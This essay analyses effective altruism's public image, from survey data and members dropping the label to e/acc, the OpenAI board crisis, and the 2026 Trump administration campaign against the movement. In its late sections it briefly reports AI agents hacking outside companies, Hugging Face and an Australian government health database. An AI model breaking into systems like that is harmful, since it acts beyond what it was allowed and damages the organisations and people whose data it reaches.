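Most of the general public hadn't heard of effective altruism, before or after the collapse. The best figures come from the second wave of Pulse, a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 American adults, conducted between February and April 2025 and weighted to match the population. About 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism. That probably overstates awareness, since 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

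To find out who really knew the term, the researchers asked people to explain it in their own words. Between 1 and 2 per cent passed a permissive test, which accepted a vague allusion to the core ideas, and fewer than 1 per cent passed a stringent one, which required an unambiguous reference to a core idea or to someone associated with the movement. Bankman-Fried was better known, with 20 per cent having heard of him. Most Americans who had heard of him apparently couldn't have said what effective altruism was, which limited the damage he could do to its name.

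Among people who passed either test, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive about effective altruism and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower than those who had not, at 4.4 against 5.6 among people who passed the stringent test and 4.5 against 5.5 among those who passed the permissive one. This is only a correlation. FTX is an obvious explanation, but people who follow financial scandals may be more sceptical of rich donors anyway.

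The 65 per cent figure also comes from very few people. One per cent of 5,600 is 56, and for a simple sample of that size the margin of error is about 12 points either way. In *Pulse 2024*, the previous wave, only 51 per cent of those who passed the stringent test were positive and 38 per cent were negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between the waves, so the apparent improvement may well be noise.

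The results for people who had never heard of the movement are more reliable because that group is much larger. After reading a short description that mentioned poverty, factory farming and AI, 57 per cent liked it, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent disliked it. These views were slightly less favourable than in 2024. Republicans had one of the largest falls, with 50 per cent positive, compared with 67 per cent of Democrats.

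All this polling took place more than a year before the Trump administration began its campaign against the movement in September 2026. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) cites a later finding from *The Economist* that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it, and contrasts this with Trump's net approval rating of minus 26. The comparison favors the movement, since nearly everyone has an opinion of Trump, while people who choose to learn about effective altruism are more likely to be sympathetic to it.

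Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) own programmes has recovered. CEA's review of 2025 reports moderate falls during 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20 to 25 per cent at every level, from casual contact to deep involvement. The target was 7.5 to 10 per cent, and like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4 per cent. But some of the growth came from better email marketing and from offering more, such as nine regional summits instead of three, so it is weak evidence that outsiders think better of the name. CEA says its work on the brand has not yet produced results outside the community. It had three communications staff at the end of 2025 instead of the seven it wanted, partly because damage to the brand, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous.

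### "EA-adjacent"

"EA-adjacent" is the movement's term for people who share its ideas, friends or funders but decline its label. By April 2025, declining the label was common enough for a CEA employee to mock it in an April Fools' post, which became one of the most popular posts ever on the EA Forum. One woman had been reluctant to apply for any job that would put "EA" on her CV. After reading the post, she felt embarrassed and applied to CEA.

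Reardon thinks the usual explanation for the retreat, shame over FTX, is basically correct. But he adds that the movement was already becoming more professional, and that its leading members already increasingly agreed that AI mattered most. An AI safety group that needs an accountant has no reason to ask for a pledge, a vegan diet or an interest in moral philosophy, and it can recruit more widely if it doesn't mention them. Reardon considers this approach a worthwhile experiment that became "the only lifeboat in a storm" when FTX failed.

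Others have moved away because the movement shifted towards AI. A commenter on Reardon's essay still wanted to use evidence and reason to do a lot of good, but didn't work on AI and got less and less from the movement's conferences, funders and organisations. Someone like that could reasonably stop using the label without giving up any of the ideas.

Research on branding offers a more practical reason to drop the name. According to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*, Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $88,240 in April 2024 to test how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism and longtermism. Rethink Priorities later published three pilot studies in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*. In one of them, about 2,100 American adults saw a set of terms, descriptions of their meanings, or both. People liked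 "effective altruism" considerably less when they saw only the term than when they read what it meant. This was mainly because more of them were neutral, so the name seems to have puzzled people more than it repelled them. "Effective giving" did well even without an explanation, while longtermism did badly every way the researchers presented it.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated terms paired with descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety scored 6.00, effective giving 5.65, and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. The researchers warned against relying heavily on pilot studies, but an AI safety group reading them would have had little reason to put "effective altruism" on its website.

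### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director gives reasons other than a retreat from the effective altruism name. The organisation had begun mainly as staff for the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but now worked with many donors. People confused it with better-known bodies. It had stopped publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, so "Open" fitted less well. A naming agency proposed "Coefficient", which suggests both multiplying something and cooperating efficiently.

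The reason about donors can be checked against figures for 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that the organisation directed over $200 million that year from donors other than the couple. That is about a fifth of the roughly $1 billion it gave.

The announcement doesn't mention effective altruism, which is striking because the organisation is the movement's largest funder. But the old name didn't mention it either, so there was no label to remove. The organisation also kept the methods that tie it to the movement, including choosing causes that are important, neglected and tractable. The stated reasons probably explain most of the decision to rename, but the organisation had paid for research on the movement's brand and almost certainly saw the benefit of a fresh start.

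### Those who kept the name

CEA chose to keep promoting effective altruism as a whole, although its board had been open to a different strategy when it was looking for a new chief executive after FTX collapsed. The new chief executive, Zachary Robinson, announced in August 2024 that CEA would take a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting the movement's principles rather than any one cause. The name "effective altruism" fits this approach and "AI safety" would not, because "effective altruism" also covers someone who wants to compare AI with malaria before choosing between them.

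The policy is hard to maintain when most of the attention goes to AI. "I think it would be false to say EA is AI safety," Robinson told the news agency AFP in an interview carried by eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson granted that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said global health has received much more money for many years. That fits the 2025 estimates for the movement as a whole, though not those for Coefficient Giving.

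*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the administration's first attacks. A month later, after a conference in New York in October 2026, AFP spoke to Robinson and others. Robinson saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement, "because people are curious to learn about us now". Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Olvera, writing the same month, thought much of the movement was keeping quiet.

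Andy Masley, who helped build the movement's network in Washington, wants people to speak up for its ideas without vouching for anyone who holds them. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) compares this to explaining why capitalism is useful, which doesn't require trusting people who call themselves capitalists. He would like to drop the idea of an effective altruism "community" and treat the name as a way into a set of ideas. He also dislikes the bland defence that effective altruists "just want to do good", since critics are objecting to something much more specific.

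That is good advice for an individual writer, who has no reason to answer for Bankman-Fried, but it is harder for an organisation to follow. CEA runs conferences, supports student groups and distributes grants, so when it uses the name it is recommending people as well as ideas. Members made much the same distinction in 2022, when most still believed in the principles but many stopped trusting the institutions.

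### Is avoiding the label evasive?

In the follow-up survey, about five members had stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its ideas for every one who had permanently stopped promoting them. The real ratio is probably lower, because people who had left the movement were less likely to take part. Still, many of those who remained dropped the label to protect their work from its reputation rather than because their views had changed.

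Avoiding the name needn't be dishonest. A charity that distributes bednets can explain what it does without explaining its founders' philosophy. Helen Toner was also advising members against the label in 2014, when Bankman-Fried was unknown. Avoiding it becomes evasive when someone asks about a connection that matters and the answer misleads them.

In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it was a bit outdated. Her brother Dario also distances himself from effective altruism, though AFP describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days. Torres concludes from Anthropic's history that it "is basically an EA organization".

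Torres's description is too strong, since having an employer, investor or husband with ties to the movement doesn't make somebody a member, and people can change their minds over fifteen years. Only Daniela Amodei can say whether she identifies with the term. But her answer gives little idea of how close the company's founders and early backers were to effective altruism, or of her marriage to Holden Karnofsky, one of its leading figures. Even if she was sincere, a reader who had only that interview would be misled about the company's background.

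Reardon, who is friendly to Anthropic, thinks the company "hems and haws" about its connection to effective altruism and that denying the connection has always looked silly. Anthropic could be more candid without adopting the label. Open Philanthropy showed similar candor in 2017, when it disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to the Amodeis along with its grant to OpenAI.

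## How the name became a term of attack in AI politics

As many members stopped using the name, the movement's opponents began applying "effective altruist" to company directors, congressional staff and chief executives, some of whom had never called themselves that. The first people to organise against the movement adapted its name for their own, "effective accelerationism".

### Effective accelerationism

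In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the name was a jab at effective altruism, and Jezos admits the announcement was partly a joke. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the founders had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

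In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. They think that life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy does it better still, because it moves resources to whichever firms make good use of them. They also borrow a theorem from evolutionary biology that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. If half of an economy grows by 4 per cent a year and the other half doesn't grow, average growth starts at 2 per cent and rises as the growing half becomes a larger share. If every firm grew by 2 per cent, the average would never change. They argue that regulation slows progress because it makes firms more alike, and that nobody understands a civilisation well enough to steer it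 better than competition does.

Accelerationism inverts effective altruism, because accelerationists think it is hopeless to calculate what would do the most good for a whole society. They accuse the "anti-AGI factions of EA" of holding civilisation back through fear, and their evidence is almost entirely theoretical.

The weak step in the e/acc argument is the move from what the universe favours to what people should do. One commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. In the theorem, "fitness" only means success at spreading, and many things spread without benefiting anyone. The founders also have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines, which is close to what many AI safety researchers fear. But both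 founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took similar views to a much wider public in October 2023 with his 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and raised the question of the lives AI might end. Andreessen also described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed the names it had gone by. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which begins with "existential risk" and also includes sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. A reader could easily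 think that people worried about human extinction and people worried about corporate social responsibility were on the same side.

### The OpenAI board crisis

A month later, commentators blamed effective altruism for the chaos at OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day. On Sunday talks about Altman's return failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to follow them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI agreed to take Altman back under a new board.

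Two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, who had described it as a question in 2014, used to work at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. That autumn Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's, and over the weekend after Altman's removal the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. There was no official explanation for the removal, and some people concluded from these connections that effective altruism was the reason. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' devotion to it.

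The number of votes needed counts against that theory. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so dismissing Altman took the votes of all four others. Two of those four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, did not have comparable ties to the movement.

Later accounts suggest that the directors dismissed Altman because they distrusted him. In 2024 Toner said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and misinformed them about safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In 2025 Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit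 against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's findings, and Toner had her own decision to defend. Still, three accounts from people with quite different interests agree that the board didn't trust its chief executive. Safety probably mattered too, since directors who feared a catastrophe would have minded being misled about safety more than most. But the lack of trust is enough to explain the dismissal without effective altruism.

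According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, and some people mistakenly saw the whole debate about AI as a fight between effective accelerationism and effective altruism.

### Critics on the left

Some critics on the left object to both movements for much the same reasons. Citation Needed accuses them of distracting people from harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, by assuming that superhuman AI will arrive soon. It also accuses them of supplying a philosophy to justify whatever makes their followers rich.

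Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a larger family of ideas. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, groups effective altruism and longtermism with five others:

- transhumanism, the aim of using technology to surpass human biology
- extropianism, an older and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the belief that the singularity is coming soon and that people should help it go well
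- cosmism, the hope that intelligent life will spread through the universe
- rationalism, the programme of clearer thinking that grew up around LessWrong

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Their evidence is mainly historical. They point out that the same people, funders and institutions appear repeatedly, and that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist.

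Some of this shared history is real. The phrase "effective altruism" appeared on a singularity wiki in 2003. But people can use a term without sharing the beliefs of everyone who used it before them. The acronym TESCREAL also covers people who want to stop AGI, people who want to build it and people who mostly buy bednets. Torres connects e/acc to these ideologies as well, although its founders reject transhumanism as too attached to human beings and treat effective altruists as adversaries. Gebru and Torres can reply that rivals often share assumptions, for instance that AGI will decide humanity's future. That is a good reason to study these groups together, but not a good reason to blame people who donate to malaria charities for what an AI company does.

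Critics' harshest charge is that effective altruism is a cult. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of AI hype, refused to side with Anthropic against the Pentagon in 2026 because of the company's ties to effective altruists, and quoted Gebru's description of the movement as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". Torres also calls it a cult, but much of the evidence offered concerns hypocrisy. William MacAskill talked on television about giving away half his income while he had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his book, and Effective Ventures bought a mansion near Oxford. These facts are embarrassing for a movement that tells people to spend money carefully, but they don't show that it controls its members, who often argue with one another in public.

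Rao (2026), a blogger with many friends in the movement, makes a more interesting criticism in *EA Safety*. He thinks disputes about who belongs to the movement miss the point, and criticises a wider "EA formation" of people shaped by its ideas, including rationalists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. In his view, they are good at putting a number on their uncertainty within a model, such as 60 per cent instead of 80, but bad at doubting the model itself. The sums that compare AI grants with bednets are open to this criticism. The drawback of Rao's approach is that almost anyone who works on AI safety could count as part of the formation, even people who disagree with effective altruism.

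*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in *The New Republic* in October 2026, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. "Hoarding" poorly describes donors who give away so much. The worry about oligarchy is stronger, since a billionaire who gives away a fortune still decides where it goes.

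### Who pays for AI policy

Open Philanthropy's funding became a political issue in Washington in 2023. *Politico* reported in October that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December, *Politico* reported that it had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes how strange the newcomers seemed to officials used to arguing about racial profiling, copyright and jobs. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said the newcomers were "talking about a whole different topic, in a whole different style".

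The grants are well documented, but the claim that they direct policy is an inference. It needs more evidence, such as proof that a funder told fellows what to recommend or that an office changed its position after a fellow arrived. Legislators can also ignore their staff. But funders don't need to give orders if they support people who already agree with them, and a busy office may rely heavily on its only AI specialist. These are good reasons to disclose who pays the fellows, whatever one thinks of their advice.

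David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "AI czar", turned the criticism into a slogan. He says that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation that would make the United States less competitive. According to an essay republished by Pirate Wires (2026), six grantmakers aligned with the movement spent $1.25 billion in 2025. This total shows that the movement is rich, but much of its money goes to global health, which is unrelated to AI regulation.

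Even conservative campaigners have been accused of links to effective altruism. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, is the public face of Humans First, a group that calls for careful regulation of AI. In *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the Washington Examiner asked whether she could be the "witting or unwitting" front for a movement that effective altruists had launched. Sacks went further and promoted a blog post describing an "Effective Altruist Machine" that had infiltrated the right. *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a post on the EA Forum, is by a member of Humans First who is both an effective altruist and a political conservative. The writer is open about this overlap and angry at the suggestion that the group is a deception.

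The other side has paid for persuasion too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers" and defences of selling chips to China. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and Andreessen. Model Republic belongs to a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and it inferred most of the payments. As with the Horizon fellows, being paid doesn't show that the influencers disbelieved what they posted.

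### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the end of February 2026, the US government used the name to attack Anthropic. The company had refused to give the military unlimited use of its models, citing concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), demanded access for every lawful purpose. In a statement reproduced in the EA Forum post *Department of War*, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to gain a veto over military operations. He called its terms of service "defective altruism", declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

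Hegseth's statement gives no evidence that effective altruism was behind Anthropic's terms. One commenter on the forum pointed out that the company objected to autonomous weapons because the technology wasn't yet reliable, which is an engineering judgement that people of any philosophy could make. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes the charge more fully, claiming that effective altruists think their moral calculations entitle them to override constitutional processes. Whether a private supplier should be able to limit what an elected government does with its product is a serious question, but it doesn't depend on any connection between Anthropic's founders and effective altruism.

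### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September the administration began attacking the movement as a whole. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public concern had surged. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies.

On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world" and called the idea a hoax. That week a Department of War account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". A commenter on the EA Forum noted that the account belonged to the department's research and engineering office, not to Hegseth. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, who runs that office, told Fox News the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is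 pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) includes Hegseth's "sanctimonious rhetoric" among these attacks, although he had written the line seven months earlier.

The most detailed accusations are in a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei and calls Anthropic's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". It also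 mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly link them to Dario Amodei.

The family and funding ties are real, and the movement does care about shrimp. But giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight is different from putting foreigners above citizens. A critic can answer that equal weight has much the same result, because a dollar usually helps more people abroad. Someone who thinks Americans owe more to one another than to foreigners therefore disagrees with the movement, but that disagreement has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Altman and Musk reached the same conclusion about slowing down without being effective altruists.

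The administration's main argument about AI policy is that safety rules would let China win the race. This argument has some force against a slowdown in the United States alone, since Chinese companies could catch up, but less against an international slowdown, which Trump also rejected. It also depends on the risk from AI being small, because a country that loses control of its own AI gains little from having built it first. That may be why the argument about China came with the claim that the danger is a hoax.

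Forlini sees other motives, including fear that a slowdown would hurt AI-related shares and a wish to discredit public anxiety before it leads to legislation. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Dario Amodei as an easy foil during the midterm elections because of his politics. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird". Hostility also came from a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

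Peter Singer replied in October, defending the movement's record on saving lives and arguing that it had been right about AI. He said members had warned a decade earlier that AI might not follow human wishes, and that in 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. He denied being a doomer and contrasted the movement's giving with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. The break-ins are good evidence that AI systems can do serious things their makers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Singer also didn't answer the argument about China.

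### What the campaign achieved

The campaign doesn't seem to have calmed people down about AI. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the attacks began. A single figure can't show growth, and the calls for a slowdown and the news about hacking could have increased anti-AI feeling even without the White House's attacks.

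Its effect on the movement's name is harder to measure. In the discussion under *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, one member took Wikipedia page views as a sign of less interest than during the OpenAI crisis and far less than during the FTX collapse, and reported that views had fallen over the latest 30 days. Others replied that people who get angry on X rarely look anything up. Page views probably measure curiosity better than hostility, so many people who had never heard of effective altruism could now dislike it without the figures showing it.

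Members disagreed about what to do. The post's author called the campaign the worst public relations crisis in the movement's history and wanted its organisations to fight back, especially by talking to conservative commentators they might persuade. Another member estimated that CEA had spent only about 4 per cent of its 2025 budget on marketing and communications, and suggested spending 10 to 15 per cent. Others thought that a reply would only draw more attacks, or that Trump would soon move on.

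A few people suspected that some of the movement's leaders welcomed the attacks because a quarrel with Trump might attract young people on the left. The author thought this would be a very bad strategy, since the movement had spent 15 years trying to stay non-partisan. One member wrote a "Declaration of Effective Americanism" for people to sign, and the author signed it.
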